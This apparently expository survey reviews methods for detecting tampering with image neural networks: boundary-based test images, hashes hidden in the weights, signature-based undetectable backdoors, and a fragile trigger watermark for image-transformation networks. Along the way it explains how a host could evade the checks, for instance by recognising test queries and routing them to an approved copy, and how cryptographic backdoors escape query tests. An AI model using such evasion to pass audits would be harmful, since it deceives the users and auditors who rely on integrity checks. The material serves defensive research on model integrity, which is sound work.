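The server can do all this just by querying the classifier, without using its weights. Wang and colleagues report that it takes about one second, compared with 300 seconds for earlier methods that adjust pixels by calculating gradients.

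Tests of PublicCheck covered three backdoor attacks on classifiers of handwritten digits, small photographs and faces. Two test images revealed more than 93% of the backdoored digit classifiers, 97.9% of the photograph classifiers and almost all the face classifiers. Five images revealed all of them, as well as every pruned network, although pruning had removed only 15% to 24% of the weights and changed accuracy by less than two percentage points. Detection was easier for larger networks and those with more classes, probably because their decision boundaries are more complicated. A single image revealed about 76% of the backdoored networks with ten classes of photograph and over 88% of those with a hundred.

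With this arrangement, the user has to trust the server instead of the host. It works only if the server has the genuine model, doesn't leak the images and has no reason to favour the host. The images may also look less natural than intended. A later comparison in *Intersecting-Boundary-Sensitive Fingerprinting for Tampering Detection of DNN Models* (Bai, He and colleagues, 2024) showed visible distortions in PublicCheck's images, including a wolf with a misshapen eye.

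### Points where many classes meet

PublicCheck looks for places where two classes meet. Bai and colleagues instead put their test images where several classes are almost equally likely. Their method, IBSF, makes small changes to the pixels of an ordinary image x so as to maximise the partial entropy

H(x) = −Σ yᵢ log yᵢ

where yᵢ is the probability of class i and the sum runs over K chosen classes, normally the K most likely ones for that image. If these classes end up sharing the probability equally, H equals log K, or 0.69 for two classes and 2.30 for ten.

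Bai and colleagues offer a proof that a larger K, the number of tied classes, makes an image more sensitive. They define sensitivity as the cross-entropy between the predictions before and after tampering, −Σ (yᵢ + Δyᵢ) log yᵢ, and assume that tampering is equally likely to push the boundary in any direction. The changes Δyᵢ then average to zero, which leaves the entropy, log K. But the measure also equals log K for an unaltered network, where every Δyᵢ is zero, so the proof doesn't establish that the label is more likely to change. A simpler argument supports the idea. If tampering reordered K tied classes at random, the original label would rank first only one time in K.

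Bai and colleagues altered classifiers in six ways, including backdoors, flipped bits and compression. Small changes meant to affect only individual images were the hardest to detect. On CIFAR-10 with one test image, IBSF detected 35.7% of targeted attacks of this kind at K = 2 and 65.2% at K = 10, more than twice PublicCheck's rate. With five images and K of at least 10, it detected every change of all six types on all three datasets. Sensitive samples and PublicCheck sometimes missed the small changes even with five images, so the perfect scores in the earlier papers partly reflect the choice of attacks.

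Sensitive samples did slightly better than IBSF at K = 2 on one attack, a backdoor that mostly changes the last layer, which is the layer He and colleagues had optimised them for. IBSF was faster. With full-size photographs and the common network ResNet-50, it took 3.9 seconds to make a test image, compared with 17 for PublicCheck and 141 for sensitive samples.

Unlike PublicCheck, IBSF uses the model's weights to make its test images. Bai and colleagues argue that this is no disadvantage, because the owner already has the weights. They also argue that making test images through queries adds a risk, because someone may already have altered the model being queried.

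Another experiment tested what happens if the test images leak. An attacker with 1,000 IBSF images trained a backdoored network until it answered all of them correctly. Those images no longer detected the backdoor, but detection with fresh ones fell by only about 10%. A tester who keeps making new images can therefore still detect tampering after a large leak.

### Hiding the check in the weights

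Someone with access to the weights can embed an integrity check in them. Gao and colleagues describe a 2020 method that hides a SHA-256 hash of the model in the weights that least affect its output. Since hiding the hash changes the weights, the checker must undo that change exactly before comparing hashes.

The method does this with histogram shifting, a technique from image watermarking. In the list 3, 4, 4, 5, 4, 6, the most common value is 4. Adding 1 to every value above 4 gives 3, 4, 4, 6, 4, 7 and leaves 5 unused. Each 4 can now carry one bit by staying a 4 for a zero or becoming a 5 for a one. Hiding the bits 1, 0, 1 gives 3, 5, 4, 6, 5, 7. Anyone who knows the rule can read the three bits, then restore the original list by turning the 5s back into 4s and subtracting 1 from every value above 5.

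An ordinary hash stored beside the model file is simpler than one hidden in the weights and detects changes just as well. The hidden hash travels with the weights, but unless the method also uses a secret key, an attacker who knows the method can alter the model and then hide a new hash. Detecting every change is the main advantage of having the weights, but Gao and colleagues point out that one hidden-hash scheme from 2021 missed some changes.

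Some of the schemes can also locate damage. If the maker divides the weights into blocks and hides a separate check for each, a failed check shows which block has changed. Other schemes can repair damage. They use the least significant bits of the weights to store both checks and information from which the user can rebuild a damaged part. Changing the last bit of a 32-bit weight alters its value by at most about one part in eight million. A 2024 scheme hides 20 bits in each 32-bit weight and reserves one more to limit the loss of accuracy. Repair is useful against faulty memory or a few flipped bits, particularly on a device that can't easily download a new copy. It doesn't help against a host that replaces the whole model, because the host would leave the checks out.

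### A host that recognises the test

A host with a copy of the approved model can pass any query test by sending the test images to that copy and everything else to a cheaper or backdoored one. Wang and colleagues include this attack in their threat model, where the host trains a separate program to pick out test queries. The host doesn't need the copy for images it has seen before, because it can store the right answers.

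A host can badly weaken a test even if it recognises only some of the test images. Suppose each image has a 0.9 chance of exposing an altered network. A test with five independent images would then miss the alteration about once in 100,000 runs. If the host recognises nine out of ten test images and sends those to the original network, each image has only a 0.09 chance of exposing the alteration, and the five-image test misses it about 62% of the time.

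All three methods for making natural-looking test images try to keep them from being recognized by limiting changes to the picture. A host with the approved model can still detect them by running it on each query and checking how close the scores of the top classes are. Ordinary photographs rarely produce a tie, while IBSF's images are designed to produce one, sometimes among ten or more classes. Wang and colleagues suggest filtering test images by the classifier's confidence. This would make them harder to spot but less sensitive to changes in the classifier, because they would be farther from its decision boundary.

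A host that substitutes a cheaper model to save money would lose those savings if it ran the approved model on every query. It could instead run the cheaper model first and use the approved one only when the cheaper one has low confidence. This would send many boundary images to the approved model even if the host made no attempt to identify tests. An attacker who wants to hide a backdoor and doesn't care about the cost can run both models on every query. The method of He and colleagues doesn't cover what the host actually executes, and they refer readers to secure hardware for that.

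### Backdoors that no query can find

A backdoored classifier can pass query tests even if its host treats every query alike. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim et al., 2022) proves this for classifiers with two possible answers, under standard cryptographic assumptions. An attacker produces a backdoored classifier and a secret key, and anyone with the key can reverse the classifier's answer on any input by changing the input slightly.

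"Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models" proves that if secure digital signatures exist, an attacker can add a backdoor with a secret key to any classifier so that nobody without the key can feasibly find a single input on which the original and backdoored versions differ. This holds even for a tester who can query both versions as many times as time allows. "Feasibly" here means with a polynomial-time algorithm that has more than a negligible chance of success.

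The construction relies on signatures, which are easy to check but practically impossible to forge. The backdoored classifier checks whether a few inconspicuous details of the input form a valid signature on the rest. If they do, it reverses its answer. Otherwise it answers exactly as the original would. Finding an input on which the two classifiers differ would therefore require forging a signature. In a colour image of 128 by 128 pixels, a 512-bit signature would fit into the last bits of about 1% of the values, a change too small to see. Goldwasser and colleagues add that even someone who has seen inputs with valid signatures can't produce new ones.

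A customer who has the original classifier and can query the host's version is in the same position as the tester in the theorem. No method of choosing test images, whether by gradient or by decision boundary, would help the customer detect the signature backdoor. The tests in this section work because fine-tuning, pruning and ordinary backdoor training change a network's outputs on many inputs besides the ones the attacker cares about, and their detection rates apply to changes of that kind. The signature backdoor changes the outputs only on the attacker's chosen inputs, so it escapes the assumption behind sensitive samples that a change in the weights will show up in the output.

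The theorem shows what an attacker could do, but it doesn't imply that every backdoor is undetectable. Its proof covers classifiers, but the signature construction doesn't depend on the output being a label, so a denoiser could also check for a signature and return the attacker's picture when it finds one. Noise removal, compression or resizing before the image reaches the network would probably destroy a signature in the least significant bits. Goldwasser and colleagues analyse a related defence, which adds random noise to each input, and warn that an attacker who knows how much noise to expect can design the backdoor to survive it.

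They also proved a stronger result for testers who can see the weights and the training data, but only for two simple kinds of network that rely on random features. An attacker who controls only the random numbers used in training these networks can plant a backdoor that no feasible examination will find. The proofs assume that certain mathematical problems are hard to solve, and the result does not cover a tester who can compare the network's weights with those of an approved copy.

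## A fragile watermark for image transformation networks

The triggers that Zhu and colleagues planted in classifiers each produce a label. In 2024, Robinette and colleagues at Vanderbilt University adapted the idea to networks that output images. The maker trains the network to work normally on ordinary images and to return a set picture, the mark, whenever the input contains the trigger. If someone later changes the weights, the trigger should stop producing the mark. The team describes this as the first fragile watermark for image transformation and generation networks. A 2024 survey by Gao and colleagues deals mainly with methods for image classifiers.

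### What counts as a fragile watermark

Robinette and colleagues set three criteria for a successful fragile watermark and gave each one a numerical test.

| Criterion | Requirement | Test for networks that output images |
|---|---|---|
| Fidelity | The mark does not significantly harm the network's normal work | Mean squared error (MSE) is within 0.02 of an unmarked network's |
| Retrievability | The trigger reliably produces the mark before anyone attacks the network | Normalised cross-correlation (NCC) between output and mark is above 0.95 |
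| Fragility | Any alteration corrupts or removes the mark | NCC between output and mark is below 0.95 |

They took the 0.95 threshold from earlier work on ownership marks. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2020), for example, counted a hidden mark as found if its NCC was above 0.95 in *Model Watermarking for Image Processing Networks*, and finding the mark supported an owner's claim to a suspicious copy. The fragile scheme instead treats a score below 0.95 as a sign of tampering.

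The formal definition of fragility also requires that the altered network still handle clean images properly. A ruined network would fail to return the mark too, but its users would notice the damage even without a watermark.

### Image outputs and label outputs

The form of the watermark depends on the network's task. In an immediate task, the network outputs an image, so the mark can be any picture the maker chooses. Such tasks include denoising, filling in missing parts of a picture, and "deboning", which removes the ribs from a chest X-ray. In a downstream task, the network interprets the image and outputs something else, such as a label for each pixel or the coordinates of a box around an object. The maker has to express the mark in that form. A segmentation network, for example, can return a preset pattern of labels. Robinette and colleagues suggest that an object detector could return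 preset box positions or class names, but segmentation is the only downstream task they tested.

### Training the network

They explain the method for immediate tasks with reconstruction, where the network has to return its input unchanged. Let F be the network, x a clean image, x_w an image with the trigger and w the mark. Training works as follows:

1. The maker adds the trigger to images and assigns the mark to them as the correct answer. The correct answer for a clean image is the image itself.
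2. The network processes images of both kinds.
3. The training program measures how far each output is from its correct answer.
4. It adjusts the weights to reduce the combined error, then repeats the process with more images.

The combined error, or loss, is

L = MSE(x, F(x)) + α · MSE(w, F(x_w))

The first term is the error on the normal task. For a denoiser, it would compare the output with the noise-free image. The second term is the error on the watermark, and α sets how much it counts.

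To let others check the network, the maker provides a set of trigger images, and the network passes if

F(x_w) ≈ w for every x_w in the set

where ≈ means an NCC above 0.95. The person running the check needs only the trigger images, the mark and the ability to send queries. Read literally, the rule rejects a network that fails on a single trigger image. In the experiments, the team applied the threshold to the average NCC.

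### From a purple patch to a green picture

In the main experiment, the trigger was a small purple patch in the top-left corner of a photograph and the mark was a solid green image. One of the networks was UNet, a common design that shrinks an image in stages, enlarges it again, and passes fine detail directly from the shrinking half to the enlarging half.

Suppose a developer trains UNet on 40,000 photographs from ImageNet. The developer trains the network to return ordinary photographs unchanged, but to output a solid green image for any photograph with a purple patch in the corner. Because the output is the same for every photograph with the patch, the network learns to respond to the patch regardless of what else the picture shows.

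After ten epochs, or passes through the training images, the marked UNet copied clean photographs with a peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR) of 32.96 dB, compared with 34.61 dB for an unmarked UNet. For photographs with the patch, the average NCC between the output and the green image was 1.0000. A user who sends patched photographs at this point gets green images back, so the network passes the integrity check.

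Someone then fine-tunes the network for one epoch. When the user sends the same patched photographs, the outputs have an average NCC of 0.0282 with the green image, far below 0.95, so the network fails the check. Fine-tuning for five epochs instead gives 0.0196, and training the network on a new trigger and mark gives 0.0063.

The user would get scores about this low if the network simply copied the patched photograph. A solid green image has a high value in its green channel and low, equal values in red and blue. If NCC covers all three channels together, a photograph scores well against the green image only if its green channel is brighter than the other two. ImageNet photographs average about 0.49 in red, 0.46 in green and 0.41 in blue. Green is barely above the overall average of 0.45, so the NCC is only about 0.02.

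### Results for seven networks

Robinette and colleagues repeated this test with six other network designs: LinkNet, FPN, PSPNet, PAN, LRASPP and DeepLabV3. They took all seven designs, including the first, from two standard software libraries, with weights pretrained on ImageNet. They ran every experiment on one Mac with an eight-core processor and 16 GB of memory, using images of 128 by 128 pixels.

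They took 50,000 training images and 10,000 test images from each of CIFAR-10 and CLWD, a set of natural images often used in watermarking research. They also drew 50,000 images at random from ImageNet and kept 10,000 of these for testing.

After training, they attacked each network in three ways. They fine-tuned it for one epoch, fine-tuned it for five epochs, or overwrote the mark by training in a new trigger and response. The table gives the results for ImageNet.

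| Network | PSNR without mark (dB) | PSNR with mark (dB) | NCC before attack | After 1 epoch | After 5 epochs | After overwriting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UNet | 34.61 | 32.96 | 1.0000 | 0.0282 | 0.0196 | 0.0063 |
| LinkNet | 32.18 | 29.85 | 0.9999 | 0.0484 | 0.0073 | 0.0241 |
| FPN | 23.67 | 23.53 | 0.9999 | 0.0491 | 0.0190 | 0.0276 |
| PSPNet | 20.69 | 20.73 | 1.0000 | 0.0218 | 0.0165 | 0.0280 |
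| PAN | 23.83 | 23.70 | 0.9999 | 0.0223 | 0.0132 | 0.0247 |
| LRASPP | 20.91 | 20.85 | 1.0000 | −0.5521 | 0.0116 | 0.0297 |
| DeepLabV3 | 21.04 | 20.90 | 1.0000 | 0.0289 | 0.0227 | 0.0271 |

Some of these networks copy photographs poorly even without a watermark, because their designers built them for segmentation. The team wanted to test the watermark and did not try to improve the copying. Scores were higher on CIFAR-10, probably because its original pictures are only 32 pixels across and have little fine detail when enlarged.

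Before any attack, each network's NCC was at least 0.998 on all three collections. The three attacks gave 63 results, all below 0.95, and 59 of them were between −0.03 and 0.06. Only one was higher than this range, at 0.5453, for LRASPP on CIFAR-10 after one epoch of fine-tuning, and it fell to 0.0333 after five. The other three exceptions were negative. LRASPP scored −0.5521 on ImageNet after one epoch, and DeepLabV3 scored −0.3035 and −0.1285 on CIFAR-10 after one and five epochs. A negative score against a green image means the output had less green than red and blue overall, so the mark had broken in these cases too.

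The watermark's effect on normal performance varied. PSNR was higher with the watermark than without it in 8 of the 21 combinations of network and dataset. The largest drop in PSNR was for PAN on CIFAR-10, from 39.87 to 34.90 dB. Its MSE rose from 0.0001 to 0.0006, well within the limit of 0.02, so it passed the fidelity test, as did all the others.

### Two robust schemes for comparison

Robinette and colleagues had no earlier fragile watermark for this kind of network to compare with theirs, so they adapted two robust ones from Zhang and colleagues. Zhang and colleagues wanted to catch thieves who send many images to someone else's network and train a new network to imitate its outputs. These thieves never see the original weights, so a mark in those weights would not help the owner.

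Zhang and colleagues therefore put the mark in the outputs. A hiding network adds a faint picture, such as a logo, to every image before the customer receives it. An imitation model trained on those images learns to reproduce the picture, and an extracting network can recover it from the imitation's outputs. They tested this on removing rain from photographs and ribs from chest X-rays. The hidden picture was hard to see, with a PSNR of 39.98 dB between marked and unmarked photographs and 47.89 dB for the X-rays.

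The extracting network needed two kinds of extra training. At first it tended to output the logo for any image, which would have made the test worthless as evidence, so Zhang and colleagues also trained it to return a blank picture for images without a mark. It also failed on the outputs of imitations, where the logo was noisier than in the original outputs. They built one imitation themselves and trained the extracting network on its outputs. This raised the success rate on four kinds of imitation from 0% to 92% for one kind on the X-ray task and to 100% in every other case.

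The first comparison scheme puts the hidden mark into the target network's behaviour. A hiding network embeds the mark in clean images to make "containers", which look almost the same as the originals. Robinette and colleagues trained the target network to output containers whether it received a container or a clean image. The extracting network reads the mark from these outputs.

In the second scheme, the target network learns only its normal task. The hiding network runs after it and adds the mark to each output before the user sees it. The user can only query the whole system and does not know about the extra step. Altering the target network does not change the hiding network.

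Both schemes had an NCC of 1.0000 after every attack on all three collections. They met the criteria for fidelity and retrievability but failed on fragility. Robinette and colleagues expected this of robust watermarks and use the comparison to illustrate how they differ from fragile ones.

### Segmentation of the retina

For segmentation, the network has to choose a label for each pixel, so the training loss uses cross-entropy in place of MSE. The cross-entropy for a pixel is −log p, where p is the probability that the network gives to the correct label. It is 0.11 if p is 0.9 and 2.30 if p is 0.1, so confident mistakes cost the most. With y for the network's labels on a clean image, t for the correct labels, y_w for its labels on a trigger image and w for the mark, the loss is

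L = CE(y, t) + CE(y_w, w)

where CE is the cross-entropy. The two terms have equal weight.

Robinette and colleagues tested this on RIM-ONE DL, a set of retinal photographs for glaucoma research, with 311 images for training and 174 for testing. The network labels each pixel as background or optic disc, the spot where the optic nerve leaves the eye, and returns a mask, a black-and-white map of these labels. When the photograph contains the trigger, the network should instead return a mask with a white patch in the top-left corner.

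They measured normal performance by intersection over union (IoU), the area shared by the predicted and true discs divided by the total area the two discs cover. A perfect prediction has an IoU of 1. If each disc covers 100 pixels and they share 90, the IoU is 90/110, or about 0.82.

| Network | IoU with mark | NCC before attack | After 1 epoch | After 5 epochs | After overwriting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
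| UNet | 0.9212 | 1.0000 | 0.1010 | 0.0097 | 0.0174 |
| LinkNet | 0.9229 | 0.9999 | 0.4518 | 0.4761 | 0.2974 |
| FPN | 0.9227 | 1.0000 | 0.0625 | 0.0210 | 0.1289 |
| PSPNet | 0.9164 | 0.9884 | 0.7254 | 0.6423 | 0.3367 |
| PAN | 0.9212 | 0.9992 | 0.0358 | 0.0439 | 0.0565 |
| LRASPP | 0.9197 | 0.9994 | 0.1163 | 0.0566 | −0.1086 |
| DeepLabV3 | 0.9196 | 0.9996 | 0.0723 | 0.0279 | −0.0126 |

For all seven networks, the reported IoU was the same to four decimal places with and without the mark. Every attack again brought the NCC below 0.95, but the mark broke less completely than in the reconstruction test. PSPNet's NCC was still 0.7254 after one epoch of fine-tuning and 0.6423 after five, and LinkNet's stayed at nearly 0.5 after fine-tuning. The white patch had probably survived in part, or on some of the images. The networks segmented clean photographs about as well as before the attacks.

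### Fake triggers

A watermark that responded to many different patches would be easy to set off by accident, and an attacker could find a working trigger by guessing. Robinette and colleagues tried nine fake triggers on a watermarked network. Four were purple patches in the wrong place, either another corner or the centre. The other five were in the correct corner but had the wrong colour.

The purple patches in the wrong place all gave an NCC of about 0.02 with the green image, the score expected for a plain copy of a photograph. Patches of the wrong colour gave scores from 0.0196 (blue) to 0.0607 (green). The network had therefore learned both the colour and the position of the real trigger. The team acknowledges that an attacker who already knows the trigger and the mark might get past the check.

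### How much weight the mark needs

The number α in the training loss could affect all three criteria. Robinette and colleagues thought a high value might harm normal performance, while a low one might leave the mark too weak to detect or too resistant to change. They tried six values from 0 to 1.

When α was 0, training did not account for the mark, and the NCC was only 0.1209. The NCC was already 0.9984 at an α of 0.2 and rose to just 0.9993 at 1. The attacks broke the mark equally well at every α above 0, leaving NCCs between 0.0173 and 0.0490.

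One likely reason that α matters so little is that the error on the mark is large at the start. A network that copies photographs well might have an MSE of 0.0005 on its normal task. If it copies a trigger image when it should return an unrelated picture, the MSE for that image is often around 0.1. With α at 0.2, the mark then adds 0.02 to the loss, 40 times as much as the normal task. Training will reduce the error on the trigger images until the network has learned the mark.

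### Other triggers and marks

The team also tried three other triggers on ImageNet photographs, keeping the green image as the mark. One was a block of solid colour that filled the whole image, and another was an image of random noise. The third used steganography, hiding a conference logo in the least significant bits of a photograph's pixel values, where it is invisible.

All seven networks learned all these triggers, with NCCs of at least 0.996, and every attack broke the watermarks. The noise trigger degraded the normal task least. LinkNet, for instance, scored 32.18 dB without a watermark, 30.95 dB with the noise trigger, 29.46 dB with steganography and 26.45 dB with the solid block.

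After an attack, the solid block usually gave an NCC close to −1, whereas the patch had given about 0. If the block was purple like the patch, this again suggests that the altered networks were copying their input. Purple is strong in red and blue and weak in green, so the NCC between a purple image and a green one is −1.

Changing the mark made more difference. Robinette and colleagues went back to the purple patch as the trigger and tried two alternatives to the solid green image. With a coloured patch as the mark, all seven networks passed before the attacks, with NCCs from 0.9578 to 1.0000. After the attacks, the scores were much higher than for the green image. UNet, LinkNet, FPN and PAN scored about 0.6, and the other three scored about 0.87 after fine-tuning, with DeepLabV3 highest at 0.8768. The scores were probably higher because the patch fills only part of the picture, so an output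 without it can still match the rest. They were all still below 0.95, so the marks counted as broken.

The other mark was a detailed photograph of a flower. UNet returned it almost perfectly, with an NCC of 0.9993, and LinkNet and FPN also passed, with 0.9869 and 0.9696. Four networks failed before anyone had attacked them:

| Network | NCC with the flower before any attack |
|---|---|
| DeepLabV3 | 0.9382 |
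| PSPNet | 0.9261 |
| PAN | 0.9185 |
| LRASPP | 0.8986 |

A maker who chose this mark for one of these four networks would get a false alarm even if the network were unaltered. Robinette and colleagues blame the networks' designs, which shrink the image heavily or use output stages meant for classification, and so lose the fine detail the flower needs. They advise makers to choose a mark that the network can produce. A solid colour worked for all seven networks.

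### Later work

Robinette (2025) returns to the subject in a Vanderbilt doctoral dissertation, *Deep Learning Enabled Methods for Information Hiding*. The abstract lists fragile watermarks with triggers as a topic, along with the removal of hidden information from media and the robustness of malware detectors. It does not mention any extension to other kinds of network.

*AuthPrint* (Yao and Juarez, 2025), a later method for checking the integrity of image generators, leaves the generator unchanged and neither uses nor cites the Vanderbilt scheme. An auditor secretly picks some pixel positions and trains a second network to predict their values from the whole picture. This network makes larger errors on pictures from a different generator, so the auditor can test ordinary outputs without a trigger. Yao and Juarez avoid adding anything to the generator because they assume that its provider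 may be dishonest. A provider with both the marked and unmarked versions could compare them to find or remove the mark.

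## What the fragile watermark's experiments do and do not establish

In the Vanderbilt team's reconstruction tests, all 63 attacks broke the mark, and most left no trace of it. But every attack retrained the network, and the team compared its scheme only with marks designed to survive attacks. The tests don't show whether the scheme would detect a small or careful change, and other researchers' results with very similar marks suggest that it might not.

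### Which networks and which changes

Robinette and colleagues tested their scheme on seven networks, all segmentation designs, which they trained to copy photographs or to outline the optic disc. They present the scheme as one for image transformation and generation models, but they didn't test it on a denoiser, a super-resolution network, a diffusion model or a generative adversarial network (GAN), a generator trained to produce images that a second network classifies as real.

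It is at least possible to plant a trigger in a generator. Ong, Chan and colleagues (2021), in *Protecting Intellectual Property of Generative Adversarial Networks from Ambiguity Attacks*, did so in three GANs. One of these makes pictures from a list of random numbers z, so it has no input image to carry a patch. Ong and colleagues replaced some of the numbers with a constant c:

f(z) = z ⊙ b + c(1 − b)

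Here b is a list of ones and zeros, and ⊙ multiplies matching entries. A position with a one keeps its random number, and a position with a zero gets c. The generator learns to add a logo to the picture whenever its input has been altered this way. The other two GANs take images as input, so their trigger was noise added to the image. The Vanderbilt scheme could probably be extended to generators in the same way. But Ong and colleagues wanted an ownership mark, and they report that theirs withstands removal attempts, so a response planted in a generator isn't necessarily fragile.

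The experiments also test a narrow range of attacks. According to Gao and colleagues, researchers usually test fragile marks against fine-tuning, pruning, quantisation and backdoors. Robinette and colleagues fine-tuned their networks and overwrote the mark with a new trigger and response. Overwriting is much the same as planting a backdoor, so they covered two of these four attacks. They didn't try pruning, quantisation, flipped bits or edits to a few weights.

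Fine-tuning is a reasonable place to start. Adi, Baum and colleagues (2018), in *Turning Your Weakness Into a Strength*, consider it the most probable attack, because people fine-tune models often and need less data and computing power than for full training. But the Vanderbilt version was a heavy dose. With 40,000 ImageNet photographs in batches of 32, one epoch adjusts the weights 1,250 times. The training method, Adam, can move each weight by about 0.001 at every adjustment with the settings the team used for the original training. (They give no separate settings for the attacks.)

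The retinal experiment came closer to testing a small change. It had only 311 training images, so one epoch meant about ten weight updates if the batch size was the same. After those updates, PSPNet's normalised cross-correlation (NCC) with the mark was 0.73, compared with 0.02 after 1,250 updates in the photograph test. LinkNet's was 0.45, compared with 0.05. The comparison is imperfect because the tasks and marks also differed, but it suggests that the mark fades as training goes on. A smaller change might leave the NCC above the 0.95 threshold.

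The team shows sample pictures as evidence that the attacked networks still worked normally, but gives no scores for clean images after the attacks.

### A comparison with a known outcome

Both comparison schemes survived every attack, as their designers intended. In one, a separate hiding network adds the mark to the target network's output. *Deep Model Intellectual Property Protection via Deep Watermarking* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2021) describes a similar design, in which a "barrier" after the target model embeds the watermark. If someone replaced the target with a program that blurred every photograph, the hiding network would still mark the blurred photographs. The scheme therefore fails as an integrity check because of its design, and this could be known without an experiment.

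In fairness, the team had no earlier fragile watermark for such networks to compare with. Even ownership watermarks are scarce in this area, and *Watermarking Image Processing Models* (2026) still describes image processing models as under-researched. But the Vanderbilt paper's abstract also reports that the scheme outperforms the baselines by 94%, a figure that mainly reflects the watermarks' different purposes.

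The team could instead have adapted a fragile method from classifiers, though not all of them would transfer. Quan, Teng and colleagues point out in *Watermarking Deep Neural Networks in Image Processing* that classification involves finding boundaries between classes and image processing doesn't, so test images near a boundary have no direct equivalent. The sensitive samples of He and colleagues avoid this problem because their formula adds up how strongly each output responds to changes in the weights, and the outputs could be pixel values instead of class scores. Boundary methods might still suit segmentation networks, which choose a class for every pixel.

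### Thresholds that let too much through

Robinette and colleagues allow the mark to raise a network's mean squared error (MSE) by up to 0.02. They chose this value to be comparable to their NCC threshold, although the two measures have different scales. A network with a peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR) of 40 dB has an MSE of 0.0001. If the mark raised that to 0.0201, the PSNR would fall to about 17 dB and the pictures would be badly degraded, but the network would still meet the limit.

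The losses they measured were much smaller. Across the 21 combinations of network and dataset, the median change in PSNR was a loss of 0.09 dB, and only five networks lost more than 1 dB. PAN lost the most, 5 dB on CIFAR-10. Other choices of trigger and mark sometimes caused large losses too. On ImageNet, LinkNet lost 5.7 dB with a solid block as the trigger and 4.8 dB with the flower as the mark. A company selling a medical denoiser would probably reject losses of that size, so it would need a much stricter limit than 0.02.

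Some of these differences may be due to chance. DeepLabV3 gained 2.2 dB on CIFAR-10 when it had to learn the mark as well, though there is no obvious reason the extra task would help. Training the same network twice gives slightly different results, and the paper doesn't report repeated runs. The segmentation scores, by contrast, are identical to four decimal places with and without the mark. Separately trained networks rarely agree that closely, so the paper may list one measurement twice. If so, it doesn't show how much the mark degrades segmentation.

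The NCC threshold matters more for detecting attacks. Ownership researchers set it at 0.95 so that a damaged mark would still count, but a fragile mark should fail when it is damaged. Suppose the mark is pure green and an altered network adds errors unrelated to it. Then

NCC = 1/√(1 + σₑ²/σₘ²)

where σₘ is the standard deviation of the mark's values, 0.471 for pure green, and σₑ is that of the errors. The NCC stays above 0.95 until σₑ reaches 0.155, or about 40 of the 255 brightness levels. An observer would see a visibly spoiled green image that still passes.

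A maker could easily set a stricter threshold. Before the attacks, 20 of the 21 networks scored at least 0.9998 with the green image, and the other scored 0.9981. A threshold of 0.999 would reduce the tolerated error to about five brightness levels, but it would also cause a false alarm for the network that scored 0.9981.

Averaging the scores can also hide a failure. If 96 of 100 trigger images produce a perfect mark and the other four produce marks with an NCC of 0, the average is 0.96 and the network passes. In tests for classifiers, according to *PromptLA* (2024), one wrong answer to a trigger is enough to reveal a change.

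Stricter thresholds wouldn't have changed the main results, because retraining pushed most scores close to zero. They would matter for the smaller changes that the team didn't test.

### The same training makes durable marks

The Vanderbilt training loss adds the error on the normal task to the error on the watermark, and no term in it rewards fragility. Jiang and colleagues start from essentially the same sum to plant a backdoor that they want to last in denoising networks. Zhu and colleagues, by contrast, added a variance term to keep their classifier's triggers near a decision boundary. Without that term, the same triggers produced a robust watermark.

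Jiang and colleagues fine-tuned their backdoored denoisers on clean images, using a tenth of the original training data. The table gives the structural similarity (SSIM) between the output for a triggered input and the attacker's picture.

| Network | Before | 10 epochs | 20 epochs | 30 epochs | 40 epochs | 50 epochs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPIR | 0.9991 | 0.9990 | 0.9991 | 0.9987 | 0.9989 | 0.9985 |
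| SCUNet | 0.9986 | 0.9989 | 0.9981 | 0.9986 | 0.9992 | 0.9980 |
| MPRNet | 0.9995 | 0.9995 | 0.9994 | 0.9992 | 0.9988 | 0.9990 |
| MIRNet | 0.9994 | 0.9994 | 0.9994 | 0.9983 | 0.9989 | 0.9994 |
| ESRGAN | 0.9992 | 0.9978 | 0.9987 | 0.9983 | 0.9987 | 0.9985 |

Fifty epochs on a tenth of the data equal five passes over the full set, the same number as in the longer Vanderbilt attack. That attack removed the mark, but the training here hardly changed the planted response.

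Adi and colleagues had already used triggers as robust ownership marks in classifiers. They gave each of 100 abstract images a random label and trained a ResNet-18 network to return those labels. They then fine-tuned the network for as many epochs as the original training in four ways, updating either the last layer or all layers, and starting the last layer from either its existing weights or random ones. Networks trained on the triggers from the start still returned the assigned labels for about as many of them after each kind of fine-tuning. Triggers added to an already trained network were less durable, and on CIFAR-100, retraining all layers with a randomly initialised last layer removed many of them.

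Planting a second set of 100 triggers didn't remove the first set either. After further fine-tuning, the network recognised the original triggers even better, while its accuracy on the new ones dropped sharply. In the Vanderbilt tests, however, overwriting broke the original mark every time.

Further training on new data damaged the watermark more. Adi and colleagues trained the model on other image collections, including STL-10, another set of labelled photographs, then restored the original last layer to test the triggers.

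| Original data | Further training on | Accuracy on the new data | Triggers still recognised |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | ImageNet | 66.6% | 100% |
| CIFAR-10 | STL-10 | 81.9% | 72% |
| CIFAR-100 | STL-10 | 77.3% | 62% |
| ImageNet | CIFAR-10 | 90.5% | 24% |

An unmarked ImageNet network got none of the triggers right, so even 24% is far above chance. Neither Adi and colleagues nor Jiang and colleagues tested pruning. Quan and colleagues tested compression, fine-tuning and overwriting on marks in denoising and super-resolution networks, and report that the marks survived all three.

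Several teams have found that planted responses last, and one has found that they break. The size of the weight changes could explain much of the difference. Adi and colleagues used stochastic gradient descent, which moves each weight by its gradient times the learning rate. They fine-tuned at the last, lowest rate from training, which was probably 0.001. Most gradients in a well-trained network are small, so the weights barely move. The Vanderbilt team used Adam, which rescales the gradients and so keeps the weights moving. At a learning rate of 0.001, a weight whose gradient stays at 0.001 moves by 0.000001 per step under gradient descent and by about 0.001 under Adam. Jiang and colleagues also used Adam for training, but at a tenth of the Vanderbilt team's learning rate.

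The trigger may matter as well. Quan and colleagues use random noise because it is unlike any photograph, so fine-tuning on photographs should not change the response to it. The Vanderbilt patch sits on an ordinary photograph, so a network fine-tuned to copy photographs may well start copying the patched ones too. But Robinette and colleagues also tried noise as a trigger, and one epoch of fine-tuning broke that mark in all seven networks, so using a trigger unlike the training images is not enough to protect the response.

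The response itself could also affect whether a watermark or backdoor survives. Quan and colleagues train a denoiser to return a smoothed version of the noise, which is close to what it would do anyway, whereas returning a solid green image conflicts with the task of copying. The backdoor of Jiang and colleagues conflicts with its task just as much and still survives, but they computed their trigger on the network itself, so the trigger already pushed the output towards the target before the backdoor training began.

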